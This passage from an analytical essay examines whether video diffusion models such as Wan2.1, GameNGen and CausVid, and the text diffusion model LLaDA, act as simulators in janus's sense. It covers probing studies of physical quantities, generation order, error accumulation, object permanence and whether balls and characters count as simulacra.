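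There is also some evidence of early planning that doesn't depend on decoding the estimate. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) examined cross-attention, the operation that lets patches of video draw on words in the prompt, in the small Wan2.1 model. The attention patterns revealed the planned motion while the decoded video was still mostly noise.

The denoising steps seem to choose between versions of the whole clip, with the main choice made early, rather than play out the clip's events in order. When the robot's upper route fades, it fades in early and late frames alike, and the robot doesn't get any further along the lower route. One example from Wang and colleagues may be an exception. A ball had to bounce and hit a target, and its path gradually grew to its full length during denoising. The model might have been working forward from the first frame, which it had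 been given, or the later part of the path might have been more uncertain and so more blurred. To tell which, one could record the step at which the ball's position settles in each frame, over many clips, and check whether earlier frames settle first.

### Quantities in the activations

The estimated clip shows what the model would output, but the network might hold other information, which researchers look for with probes. Each layer, or block, of a transformer produces a list of numbers called activations as it processes a clip. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights fitted so that the sum predicts some quantity, such as the speed of a ball. If the probe also predicts that quantity well on clips it wasn't fitted to, the quantity is decodable from that layer.

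Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, probed the diffusion models Wan (1.3 billion parameters), CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. They used pairs of clips, one physically possible and the other not, for example because an object vanishes behind a screen or falls through a solid surface. To get activations for an existing clip, they ran the sampler in reverse, subtracting the velocity over 100 steps until the clip turned into noise.

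When the video was halfway between noise and clean, probes on the Wan model classified individual clips correctly 81.27% of the time, averaged over its blocks and two benchmarks. The same kind of probe scored 71.36% on a version of V-JEPA 2, a Meta network that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos and doesn't generate any. Probes on the compressed video that the diffusion models take as input did no better than guessing. Probes were most accurate on blocks in the middle or later part of each network, such as block 22 of 30 in Wan. On a harder and more realistic benchmark, accuracy fell to between roughly 55% and 68% for all the networks, and the diffusion models lost their general advantage.

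They also used clips of thrown balls from Kang and colleagues' simulator. On these clips, the probes predicted the ball's starting position with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for) of at least 0.99 for each diffusion model. For starting velocity, $R^2$ was 0.88 for Wan and at least 0.99 for the others, close to V-JEPA 2's.

In all three models, plausibility was decodable at nearly every noise level. The noise was made by running the sampler backwards from an existing clip. Running it forwards again recovers the clip with only minor flaws, so the noise must contain nearly all the information about that clip. The result shows that the network can extract this information from a noisy array, but not that it works out the physics in the first few passes of normal generation, where the array starts out random and there is no clip to recover yet.

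Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, added random noise instead, and their results are much weaker. They probed CogVideoX-2B on clips that other video models had generated and people had rated for physical common sense. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen plausible clip above a randomly chosen implausible one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best AUC in their comparison of layers was 0.638, at layer 10 and the highest of three noise levels. The same probe on the compressed video scored 0.101 lower.

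The activations in that study also varied strongly with the model that made the clip. Probes fitted and tested on clips from one source had an average AUC of 0.611, which fell to 0.538 when the test clips came from another source. A general sense of what is physically possible should transfer better than that, so these probes may have learned mostly how each generator tends to go wrong. Esmati and colleagues think that random noise weakens the signal by taking the network off its normal path. With only 20 reverse steps, their probe accuracy on Wan dropped from 82% to 57%, although the recovered clips still looked right. But the two studies also used different clips and labels, so the difference between their results can't be attributed entirely to the method.

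*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines what form this kind of information takes. It studies V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which encode videos but don't generate them, and leaves out diffusion models because their computation is spread over many steps. Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the network. At about the same depth, V-JEPA 2's accuracy at telling possible clips from impossible ones rose from near chance to 85–95%.

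A physics engine stores a velocity for each object and uses it in every calculation that needs it. Joseph and colleagues didn't find this kind of reuse in the encoders they studied. Acceleration was decodable as early as velocity, so the network didn't seem to derive one from the other, and the activations that carried direction had little overlap with those that separated possible clips from impossible ones. They conclude that the encoders represent physics in a distributed way that depends on the task. If diffusion models are similar, they may contain no compact state that a rule could advance through time, but Joseph and colleagues warn that diffusion models could be different.

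### Decoding a quantity and using it

A probe can find a quantity that the network never calculated. Suppose one activation holds a ball's position in frame 1 (3.0) and another holds its position in frame 2 (3.5). A probe with weights of −1 and 1 gives 0.5, the ball's speed. The probe did the subtraction, which the network itself might never do.

Comparisons with the input help with this problem. Predictions of plausibility from the compressed video were no better than chance, so the transformer must make the difference between plausible and implausible videos easier to detect. It's less clear that training is responsible, because a transformer with random weights also mixes information from different frames. An untrained transformer would therefore be a stricter baseline than the compressed video.

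The label can mislead too. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) studied a model that generates human movement rather than video. A fifth of the way through denoising, a probe for gravity during jumps had an $R^2$ of 0.820, but this score mostly reflected whether the body fell or floated, not how fast it fell. The paper also compares its probes with the model's estimate of the clean motion at the same step. This check is useful for video as well, because if the estimate already shows a falling body, finding the fall in the activations doesn't reveal hidden knowledge.

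Even a quantity that the network did calculate may have no effect on the output, since later layers can ignore it. To show that the model uses a quantity, researchers have to change it in the activations and see whether the clip changes to match. The existing interventions get only part of the way:

- Joseph and colleagues changed the represented direction of motion to within half a degree of a target, but only by adjusting dozens of dimensions together. They measured this with a probe, because their encoders produce no video. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) also intervenes on an encoder.
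- Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block of a diffusion model at a time and generated new clips. These did change, but a plausibility probe did the scoring, and random noise can make a clip worse in many ways that have nothing to do with physics. In Wan, noise had the largest effect around blocks 3 to 5, far from the block where plausibility was easiest to read.
- Tang and colleagues nudged the noisy clip at intervals during denoising, in whatever direction raised the score of a small network that judges plausibility from the activations. They report substantially better physics from CogVideoX-5B. This makes the signal useful, but it changes the model's input and doesn't isolate any one quantity.
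- Wang and colleagues ran Wan2.2 on two objects, such as a cat and a dog, and swapped the activations of a single layer between the runs. In the middle layers, this was often enough to make the model pick out the other object.

The last of these studies gives the clearest evidence, because a specific change to the activations had a specific effect. However, it concerns which object the model selects in the first denoising step, not how anything moves. An equivalent result for motion would be changing a ball's represented velocity from leftward to rightward and getting a clip of it rolling right. Esmati and colleagues describe their results as correlational overall, which seems fair for this whole group of studies.

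### From a state to a simulation

Suppose that someone did this experiment and the ball rolled right. The network would then use a represented velocity, but it still might not simulate the ball in the sense Habryka had in mind, where each moment is worked out from the one before. A railway timetable lists where a train will be at each hour, and its speed is easy to calculate from the list, but nothing in the timetable carries the train from one station to the next. A network could likewise hold a ball's position in every frame and fit all the positions together at once. (Whether that would be enough to make the ball a simulacrum is a separate question.)

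The probes for starting position and velocity can't distinguish between these possibilities. Esmati and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole clip before fitting each probe, so the result describes the clip as a whole, not the ball at a particular moment. The network also received the complete clip with noise added, so it could measure the starting velocity from the clip. A forward simulation would instead start with the velocity and produce the rest.

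If the network simulates forward in time within a single pass, computing frame 12 from frames 10 and 11, the ball's position in frame 10 should be decodable in earlier layers than its position in frame 12. Changing the represented velocity at frame 8 should then alter only the later frames. If the earlier frames also changed so that the whole path fitted the new velocity, that would suggest the model fits all the frames together. Attention in Wan2.1 runs both forward and backward in time, so either result is possible.

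## Two comparison cases, video generated in steps and text generated by denoising

Unlike GPT, Wan2.1 makes video instead of text, and it refines its whole output together instead of adding to it in order. Two other kinds of system differ from GPT in only one of these ways. Some video models generate frames in viewing order, and some language models start with all of the text blank and fill it in over several passes. Comparing these systems helps separate the effect of the medium from that of the generation order.

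### A noise level for each frame

Whole-clip training gives every frame the same amount of noise. Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Forcing*, gave each frame its own random amount. They treat noise as partial masking, since a frame without noise is fully visible and a frame of pure noise is hidden. A network that has trained on all these mixtures can denoise frames in many different orders, and the user picks the order when generating. For three frames, the percentage of noise in each could change like this:

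| Schedule | Start | Next | Next | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 100, 100, 100 | 67, 67, 67 | 33, 33, 33 | 0, 0, 0 |
| One at a time | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Staggered | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 50, 100 | 0, 0, 50 | 0, 0, 0 |

Wan2.1 uses the first schedule, and the second is autoregressive. In the third, the near future is more settled than the far future. So whether a clip is a rollout in clip time can depend on how someone runs the network as well as on its weights.

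The network Chen and colleagues built is causal, however, so frame 3 can't influence frame 1 as it could in Wan2.1, even when all three frames are denoised together. But if a user guides the clip towards a goal in its later frames, the guidance also affects earlier frames that aren't finished yet.

The network is also recurrent, meaning it carries a list of numbers from frame to frame, updates the list with each new frame and predicts from it. This is about as close as a video model gets to janus's picture of a state and a rule. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, the training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of every subsequence of frames, which counts in the model's favour on the objective test.

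On Minecraft and 3D maze footage, the model ran for about 1,000 frames, far beyond its training length, without breaking down. A next-frame model and a model with equal noise on all frames both broke down quickly. But the equal-noise model used the same causal network, so its failure is weak evidence about ordinary whole-clip models.

### Converting whole-clip models

Many fast stepwise models start out as whole-clip models. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, converted one that makes ten-second clips. Their converted model, CausVid, has the same architecture but divides the video into chunks of five latent frames, or 16 ordinary ones. Latent frame $i$ can draw on latent frame $j$ only if

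$$\left\lfloor \frac{j}{5} \right\rfloor \le \left\lfloor \frac{i}{5} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Counting from zero, frame 7 can draw on frames 0 to 9 but not on frame 10. It can therefore draw on two frames that come after it, because generation within a chunk is still whole-clip diffusion on a small scale. CausVid denoises a chunk in four passes, stores the intermediate results and moves on to the next chunk. The first pictures appear after 1.3 seconds, compared with 219 seconds for the original model, and the rest follow at 9.4 frames per second.

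janus's terms fit this quite well. The finished chunks are the state, the network is the transition rule, and each application of the rule adds a chunk, much as GPT adds a token. The four denoising passes are just the way the model draws one sample from the rule. The rule is the same for every chunk but not for every frame, since the first frame of a chunk can draw on four later ones and the last can't draw on any. janus's "time-invariant law" therefore holds only at the scale of chunks.

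Newer models generate fewer frames at a time. *FastFrames* (2026) reports that chunks of three latent frames are closer to whole-clip generation and easier to train, while single latent frames are faster. (Smaller blocks also helped with the colliding balls.) The fastest model *FastFrames* examined needs only two denoising passes for each latent frame. With so few passes, little of a separate denoising order remains.

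The conversion has a cost on the objective test. When Yin and colleagues simply restricted the attention and continued with ordinary denoising training, the quality of the video fell rapidly as it went on. So they trained CausVid by distillation instead, comparing its output with what the original model considers probable. This reduces the reverse KL divergence, which measures how improbable the new model's clips are under the target distribution:

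$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p$ is the target and $q$ is the new model. If a ball rolls left in 70% of clips and right in 30%, a model that always makes it roll left has a reverse KL divergence of ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36. Under GPT's log penalty, the same model would have an infinite loss, because it gives no probability to 30% of the data. Both measures are lowest for a perfect model, but reverse KL penalizes a model much less for leaving out rare cases. Yin and colleagues found that CausVid's output was less varied than the original model's. janus's doubt about GANs, which can do well by never drawing hands, also applies here.

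### Playable worlds

GameNGen, from Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, generates the 1993 shooting game DOOM while somebody plays it. The researchers first had an AI agent learn the game and recorded its play. They then retrained an image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, to generate the next frame from the previous frames and key presses:

$$q(o_n \mid o_{<n}, a_{\le n})$$

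In this formula, $o$ stands for the frames and $a$ for the player's actions. The model uses the last 64 frames, just over three seconds, and runs at 20 frames per second with four denoising passes per frame. Increasing the number of passes to as many as 64 didn't improve the picture. Valevski and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the previous frames constrain the next one so strongly.

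Whole-clip diffusion can't run a game like this, because it generates the whole clip before the player has pressed the later keys. A game requires the frames already shown to stay fixed while later frames still depend on the player's input.

Google DeepMind's Genie models do something similar for worlds users describe in words. Google DeepMind (2024) said that Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute. Genie 3 runs at 720p and 24 frames per second, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds* reports that it generates each frame autoregressively. Google DeepMind (2025) said that Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory extends back up to one minute.

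Genie 4 followed in October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* says that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's claim of "several minutes" for Genie 3. kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-модель Genie 4* says that Google limited public Genie 3 sessions to 60 seconds, so the doubling may describe session length more than how long the model can keep a scene consistent.

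Users can type an instruction while Genie 4 is running, for example to change the weather or add a person. Whatever its architecture, the model can't have finalized the later frames before the user typed the instruction. SMARTmania's *Genie 4* reports that a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, monitors the frames, breaks goals into steps and checks whether each step has succeeded. If a character carries out a plan, the plan may therefore come from Gemini rather than from the video model.

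### How errors build up

A stepwise model usually trains on real past frames, but when it runs, it has to work from frames it generated itself. Suppose it makes each frame 1% brighter than the one before. Nobody would notice a single step, but after 100 frames the picture is 2.7 times as bright. By then the model's input is unlike anything in its training data, which leads to further errors. Without countermeasures, GameNGen's picture deteriorated quickly after 20 to 30 frames, even when the player stood still.

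Text is less vulnerable to this. Chen and colleagues point out that next-token models tend to become unstable on continuous data such as video. A language model may give "opened" a slightly wrong probability, but the program then draws "opened" or another complete word, so the small error doesn't carry over into the text. When a slightly wrong frame returns as input, it still contains the error. A language model's own output can still lead it into an unfamiliar situation, like the one with wrong prime factors, but not through gradual fading or brightening.

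The remedies mostly involve training on imperfect histories. Valevski and colleagues added random noise to the past frames during training and gave the network the noise level, so that it learned to correct them. Chen and colleagues have the model treat its own finished frames as slightly noisy. *Accelerating Video Inverse Problem Solvers with Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2026) describes Self Forcing, a leading model that trains on its own earlier output instead of real frames. *AlayaWorld* (2026) combines corrupted histories with errors collected from the model's own rollouts.

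These remedies slightly change what the model represents. In real footage, a smear on the lens stays there in the next frame. A model trained to correct errors in its earlier frames may remove the smear, because a flaw in the scene can look like a flaw in its output. Its transition rule then combines how the world changes with a tendency to return to clean images. GPT's basic training includes no such correction, because the model doesn't generate rollouts during that training.

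A rollout can also diverge from the real sequence without getting worse. GameNGen's clips soon diverged from the real game, mostly because small differences in movement speed added up. Yet when ten people compared its clips with the real game, they identified the real one only 58% of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60% for 3.2-second clips. With three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they did no better than chance. The researchers, who knew the model's weaknesses, could often tell the two apart within seconds. For the objective test, staying realistic matters more than reproducing one particular game, just as a language model doesn't have to reproduce a particular author's next page.

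### What happens outside the frame

In the real DOOM, the computer's memory stores the position and health of a monster behind a closed door, and the screen shows only part of what is stored. GameNGen has no such record. If the player opens a door, turns away for four seconds and turns back, none of the 64 past frames the model uses shows the door, so it has to generate a likely door.

Some information remains on the screen. The model can infer the player's location from the view, and whether the player has probably defeated the enemies in an area from the ammunition and health counters. These inferences can be wrong. Valevski and colleagues say that if the player keeps shooting, GameNGen may produce an enemy, because the agent in the training footage usually shot when enemies were present.

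Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that 20% of corridors contain an enemy, and that the agent shoots 90% of the time if there is one and 5% of the time if there isn't. The probability of an enemy, given that somebody is shooting, is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.05}\approx 0.82$$

If the player shoots and the frames don't settle whether an enemy is present, a good model of the footage should make an enemy likely, even though shooting doesn't create enemies in the real game. This is a clear case of the property janus calls evidential, since the model uses the shooting as evidence of an enemy. A base language model does the same when a page of gunfire makes an enemy likely in the next paragraph. In this respect, GameNGen is more like GPT than like a game engine.

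The researchers also tested shorter histories, scoring each by how similar the generated frame was to the true one (higher is better). The score was 20.94 with one past frame, 22.03 with two and 22.36 with 64. Most of the gain came from the second frame, presumably because a single picture doesn't show which way anything is moving. Memory may still be important despite the small gain from longer histories, since most frames don't return to something the player saw earlier.

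The survey *World Models* distinguishes an environment's true state from the state a model infers from its history of observations. Video models nearly always have to rely on the inferred state, and developers have put much of their recent effort into making the history longer or easier to search. *ReWorld* (2026) stores views of landmarks by camera position, so the model can retrieve them when the user returns. But *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026) says it is still difficult to recall places from different angles, preserve the identity of moving subjects and run in real time all at once. According to SMARTmania, DeepMind acknowledges that objects in Genie 4 may not persist properly in long sessions, after several complex edits or when the user moves around.

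*Programmable World Model* (2026) criticises this approach, arguing that such memories still serve to produce pictures, so nothing in the system determines what is true in the world. In the paper's own system, a small engine stores the state and advances it, and the video model only draws the result. A monster behind a door would then be as definite as in DOOM. But the engine would fit janus's description of a law, and the video model would be more like a camera.

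### Extending a finished clip

A program can also chain whole clips, as with the longer mazes, by starting each clip from the last frames of the previous one. Chen and colleagues note that early video diffusion work already did this. If each clip has 81 frames and the program carries over five, each clip after the first adds 76 new frames, or 4.75 seconds at 16 frames per second. Each step of this rollout is therefore almost five seconds long, and later steps can't change a finished clip.

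Very little state passes from clip to clip. Five frames cover less than a third of a second, so if a woman leaves the picture half a second before a clip ends, only the prompt can carry information about her into the next one. She may come back in a different coat or not at all. Dividing the video into clips can also affect the events in it. If the model has learned to bring things to rest near the last frame, a rolling ball might slow down every five seconds even though nothing in the scene would cause it to.

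Yin and colleagues use the same method to extend CausVid's videos beyond ten seconds. One 14-minute example is slightly overexposed by the end, so errors still build up from one segment to the next. In another of their tests, a stepwise model's picture quality suddenly improved after about 20 seconds, when the window moved to a new segment. A law that applied equally at every moment wouldn't produce that jump.

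### Text from a page of blanks

LLaDA, a language model from Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, replaces noise with blanks. The training program picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and hides each token of a text with probability $t$. The network then predicts all the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\ln p(x_i\mid x_t)\right]$$

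where $x_t$ is the text with its blanks. The factor $1/t$ makes up for the smaller number of hidden tokens when $t$ is low. This loss is another bound on the log penalty for the whole text, so reducing it pushes the model towards the true distribution. BERT also fills in blanks, but it always trains with the same proportion of them. LLaDA trains with every proportion, including texts that are almost entirely blank, and so can write from scratch.

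Unlike a video denoiser, the network gives a probability for every candidate word, but it does so for each blank separately. Suppose "She flew to" precedes two blanks, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. If the program fills both blanks independently, it will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Filling one blank and running the network again avoids this, because the first word then determines the second. This is why LLaDA normally needs several passes.

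To generate a 100-token reply in four passes, the program starts with 100 blanks. The network predicts all of them, and the program keeps 25 predictions and turns the other 75 back into blanks. The next three passes leave 50 blanks, then 25, then none. In theory the program should choose at random which predictions to discard, but discarding the least confident ones works well. Tokens that the program keeps don't change again, whereas every part of a video clip can change until the last pass. LLaDA therefore fixes its text piece by piece, as GPT does, but it can fix a later part, such as the butler's confession in a murder mystery, before an earlier one.

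This is a rollout by the general definition, since the state is a partly blank page and the rule fills in more of it. But as with denoising a video, the steps don't follow the order of events in the story. Nie and colleagues also describe a version for the instruction-tuned model that divides a reply into blocks and completes them from left to right, which makes it the textual counterpart of CausVid.

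LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, and Nie and colleagues found it competitive overall with Meta's LLaMA3 8B. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that it remained behind stronger autoregressive models such as Qwen2.5. The most useful comparison is with autoregressive models that Nie and colleagues trained on the same data. LLaDA's overall performance across six tasks kept up with theirs as the amount of computation grew. Nie and colleagues conclude that abilities such as learning from examples in the prompt come from matching the distribution of the data, not from predicting tokens in order. If so, Steiner's claim that a model trained on prediction continues in the style of what it is given should hold for denoising models too. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) have since scaled the approach up to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*.

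### Reciting poems backwards

Nie and colleagues tested the effect of direction with 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. The models received one line and had to produce either the next one or the one before, without any extra training for the task. The scores were:

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |

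GPT-4o lost 48.4 points when the direction changed and Qwen lost 37.9, but LLaDA lost only 6.4. By the chain rule, the same distribution over poems determines the probabilities in both directions. GPT-4o evidently contains much of the information, since it can usually continue from the first line to the second, but it can't easily use it in reverse. The order in which a model trains and generates therefore clearly affects what it can do.

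Nie and colleagues say that LLaDA beat the other models by a large margin on previous lines, but its lead over Qwen was 4.4 points, or about 22 poems, which could be due to chance. LLaDA was also much worse at next lines. It had trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Qwen on 18 trillion, so it may have learned fewer poems. The small gap between LLaDA's own two scores is better evidence than its lead, although a model that had learned few poems would score low on next lines and so have less room to drop on previous ones. A fair test would compare models that had trained on the same poems and scored equally well on next lines.

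### Characters and dialogue

There is very little evidence on whether denoising language models sustain characters as well as autoregressive ones do. Nie and colleagues print one conversation in which LLaDA quotes two lines of a Robert Frost poem, translates them into Chinese and German, and then writes its own poem in which every sentence starts with C. The model keeps track of what "translate" refers to across turns. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) calls LLaDA's dialogue comparable to that of other tuned models. But a few successful exchanges as a helpful assistant don't show whether the model could keep a character's personality consistent for forty pages, or keep track of the different lies two characters tell.

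Conversation is also a poor test of generation order. LLaDA denoises each reply, but the earlier turns are already fixed, so the conversation as a whole is generated in order, like a video extended clip by clip. The fixed history could explain why a character stays consistent from turn to turn. To isolate the effect of denoising, researchers would need to denoise long stories in one go and compare them with stories from an autoregressive model of similar ability.

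### Which tests they pass

On janus's three tests, the systems come out roughly as follows:

| System | Objective | Time evolution | Non-identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameNGen | Approximately | Yes, frame by frame | Yes |
| CausVid | Less well, because of distillation | Yes, chunk by chunk | Yes |
| Whole-clip model with extension | Approximately | Only from clip to clip | Yes |
| LLaDA | Yes, through a likelihood bound | Only from block to block or reply to reply | Yes |

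The non-identity test doesn't distinguish between GameNGen and LLaDA. GameNGen's weights generate both the monsters and the walls, and LLaDA's can write any number of speakers. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an even clearer case, ReactiveGWM, a model of fighting games in which users give computer-controlled fighters written rules for how to react. One network animates fighters that follow different rules in the same fight.

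Whether a model passes the time-evolution test depends on the order in which it generates its output, not on the medium. GameNGen, which generates images, passes, while LLaDA passes only to the extent that it finishes one stretch of text before starting the next. The medium matters more for how well a rollout works, because small errors persist in frames, but most disappear in text when the model selects a word.

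## Whether physical objects and characters are simulacra in the same sense

GameNGen, CausVid and LLaDA all pass the non-identity test, but we can infer little from this about the things they generate. A red ball crossing a table in a video clip and a woman arguing with her brother in a language model's story may differ in ways that affect whether both should be called simulacra.

### What makes something a simulacrum

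janus never gave a checklist. In a note that followed the essay, janus wrote that simulacra stand to a simulator as things stand to physics, which makes the category very broad. It takes in rocks as well as people. A person is a thing, and so are her left hand and the couple she belongs to. A random scattering of atoms is technically a thing too, but nobody names it, because the name wouldn't help anyone explain or predict anything. By this standard, "the red ball" is a good name for part of a clip if knowing where the ball was helps a viewer predict where it will be.

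The essay and the note together suggest five criteria for a simulacrum:

- It is distinct from the model, which could equally well generate something else.
- It has properties that the model's weights don't dictate. Whether a room contains three people or four depends on the prompt and on chance.
- It persists. For janus, a character's simulacrum ends when the scene changes and he isn't in the next one, even if the text goes on.
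- Its later states depend on its earlier ones, since janus describes simulacra as things that evolve under the simulator's law.
- If it is an agent, it acts on goals. Rocks are exempt.

*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) divides simulacra into agentic and non-agentic ones by whether they have goals. When the prompt asks for a tranquil forest, the language model generates a paragraph about a stream and sunlight on moss, which the paper classes as non-agentic. When the prompt asks for a persuasive speech about recycling, the model generates a speaker who urges an audience to act. The paper doesn't discuss another difference between the examples, which is that the second output is itself a speech, whereas the first only describes a forest, in the voice of an unnamed narrator.

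*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, treats characters as less definite. It uses the example of a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object and a person tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object at the start and stick to it, but the chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. Each answer rules out some objects. If the chatbot has said that the object isn't alive and is bigger than a car, the object could still be a bridge or a cathedral. Shanahan and colleagues think roles work the same way, so the simulator never settles on one simulacrum but keeps a set of possible ones that the conversation narrows. They add that this doesn't imply that the network represents the simulacra explicitly. If they are right, a ball in a clip could be a simulacrum even if researchers never found an explicit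 representation of it in the video model's activations.

One reader of janus's note objected that a simulacrum acts across many texts, each of which contains only a small part of it. janus replied that people use a character's name both for the character in one conversation and for the character across all of them.

Video models have the same ambiguity. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes a feature that uses a short recording of a person to put them into any generated scene, with matching looks and voice. The same woman could appear in a hundred different clips. Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, told Sequoia Capital that he expected copies of people to run around in Sora, do tasks and report back. To report back, a copy has to remember what it did, and copying someone's looks and voice doesn't give the copy a memory. The woman in one clip is therefore a better candidate for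 a simulacrum than the woman across all hundred clips.

### Four cases

A ball in a clip is clearly distinct from the model and has its own properties. The same weights could have generated a cat, and they don't specify that this ball is red or that it rolls to the right. The ball usually persists, although balls in the collision experiments sometimes split or merged. It is harder to say whether its later states depend on its earlier ones. In a good clip, a viewer can predict the ball's position in frame 40 from its motion in frames 30 to 39, but the model generated all of these frames together.

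A silent person in a clip also seems to have goals. Suppose a woman stretches towards a high shelf, can't reach it and fetches a chair. This makes sense only if she wants to reach the shelf. What she wants from it may remain open, like the object in the game of twenty questions. If the shelf holds honey, jam and rice and the clip ends as she climbs onto the chair, there is no fact about which one she wanted. Someone could extend the clip several times from different noise and see her take a different item each time.

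Speech can settle the matter, because a character can say "I can't reach the honey". OpenAI's Sora 2 can generate synchronised dialogue along with video. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, though, a ten-second clip has time for only about 25 words, which is enough for a character to state a problem but not to change their mind in a way a viewer could follow.

The woman's words may also come from outside the video model. According to OpenAI, the first Sora used GPT to expand short prompts into detailed captions. If a language model adds a line of dialogue to the caption, the video model generates the image and sound of the woman saying it. Her apparent goal could come from the caption in the same way.

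A speaker in a language model's text can last longer. janus reported using GPT-3 to simulate processes that kept their continuity for up to hundreds of pages. Even in a few pages, a character can give reasons, tell a lie and later get caught. The model samples each of the speaker's words based on the text so far, so what she says on page three depends on what she said on page two, as long as page two still fits in the model's input. But she may have no face or height unless the text mentions them.

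| Criterion | Ball in a clip | Silent person | Speaking person | Speaker in a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct from the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Properties of its own | Visible ones | Visible ones | Visible and spoken ones | Mostly spoken ones |
| Persists | Usually, for seconds | Usually, for seconds | Usually, for seconds | Often for pages |
| Later states depend on earlier ones | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
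| Acts on goals | Not applicable | Apparently | Apparently, and can state them | Apparently, and can explain them |

### Things that stay the same

Developers of video models have said more about persistence than about any other criterion. They usually call it object permanence, a psychologist's term for things continuing to exist when nobody can see them. OpenAI reported that Sora could often, but not always, keep things consistent after they left the frame, and could show one character with the same appearance in several shots. Actions only sometimes had lasting effects, such as a painter's strokes, and eating didn't always change the food correctly. OpenAI selected the examples behind these observations and gave no counts.

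Peebles told Sequoia Capital that object permanence comes from attention between patches, which gives the network the context of the whole video at every position. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen at frame 30 and comes out at frame 50. The patches that show it coming out can draw directly on those that show it going in to match its colour, size and speed. The patches that show it going in can also change to match those that show it coming out.

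This explains how permanence is possible, but it doesn't show that generating all the frames together produces it. A model that works in viewing order can also match the ball coming out to the ball going in, provided the earlier frames are still in its memory. In the collision experiments, whole-clip models in fact lost track of balls more often than stepwise models with the same architecture. Peebles was comparing Sora with older frame-by-frame systems whose picture quality declined as the video went on, and whole-clip generation may well have helped there.

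On this explanation, the network may never represent the ball as being behind the screen, where no pixel shows it. It only has to make the ball look right when it comes out. Similarly, a language model doesn't have to work out what a character in a novel did between leaving a room and returning two chapters later, unless the text mentions it. For both kinds of model, permanence can mean just that a thing comes back in a state that fits how it left. janus's version of the criterion requires no more than this, and arguably less, since it allows the simulacrum to end when the character leaves.

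### How things look and how they work

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds Sora to a higher standard. In *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, he argues that Sora is at best a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks, which is different from how the world works. He contrasts Sora with a physics engine, which takes a list of objects and their locations, computes how they change over time, and can then render a view of them. In *Sora’s Surreal Physics*, he adds that the core of any world model is a stable representation of lasting entities. He thinks Sora models changes in images rather than the behavior of entities.

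How accurately a model imitates the world is a separate question from whether it produces simulacra in janus's sense. If a ball fell upwards in every clip, the physics would be wrong, but a viewer could still follow the ball. Marcus's objection matters to janus's account where it concerns lasting entities. If one ball becomes two and then none, referring to "the ball" no longer helps anyone predict what happens, so there is no longer a simulacrum.

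Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025) take a view much closer to Peebles's. Their survey describes modern video models as combining an implicit world model, which simulates how things behave, with a renderer, which turns the result into pictures. If networks had these two parts, the ball would exist in the world model before the renderer drew it. But this division is a way of thinking about the models, and a single transformer trained to remove noise has no obvious boundary between the two parts.

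Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, present the debate as whether video models discover the laws of physics or are sophisticated pixel predictors that only achieve realism. They say a model can solve their benchmark, Physics-IQ, only with a deep understanding of physical principles. Such a benchmark can show whether objects in clips behave lawfully, but not whether a network keeps anything like Marcus's list of objects. Lawful behavior is still evidence about whether objects persist and how well their later states follow from earlier ones.

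### Speech and pictures of things

Another argument treats speakers in text as a special case because a language model enacts them, whereas a video model only depicts its characters and physical objects. Real speakers and writers produce text, while footage only records how people and things look. If a character in a generated story gives a valid proof that there are infinitely many primes, the proof really is valid and a mathematician could copy it out and use it, but a generated clip of a character baking a cake doesn't produce a cake.

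The difference is real, but it exists in text as well as in video. The forest in Bereska and Gavves's example is only a description. janus counts rocks in stories as simulacra even though the text only describes them, so being merely depicted doesn't rule out a ball in a video. A clip also gives the ball many more properties than a sentence does, including a definite position in each frame.

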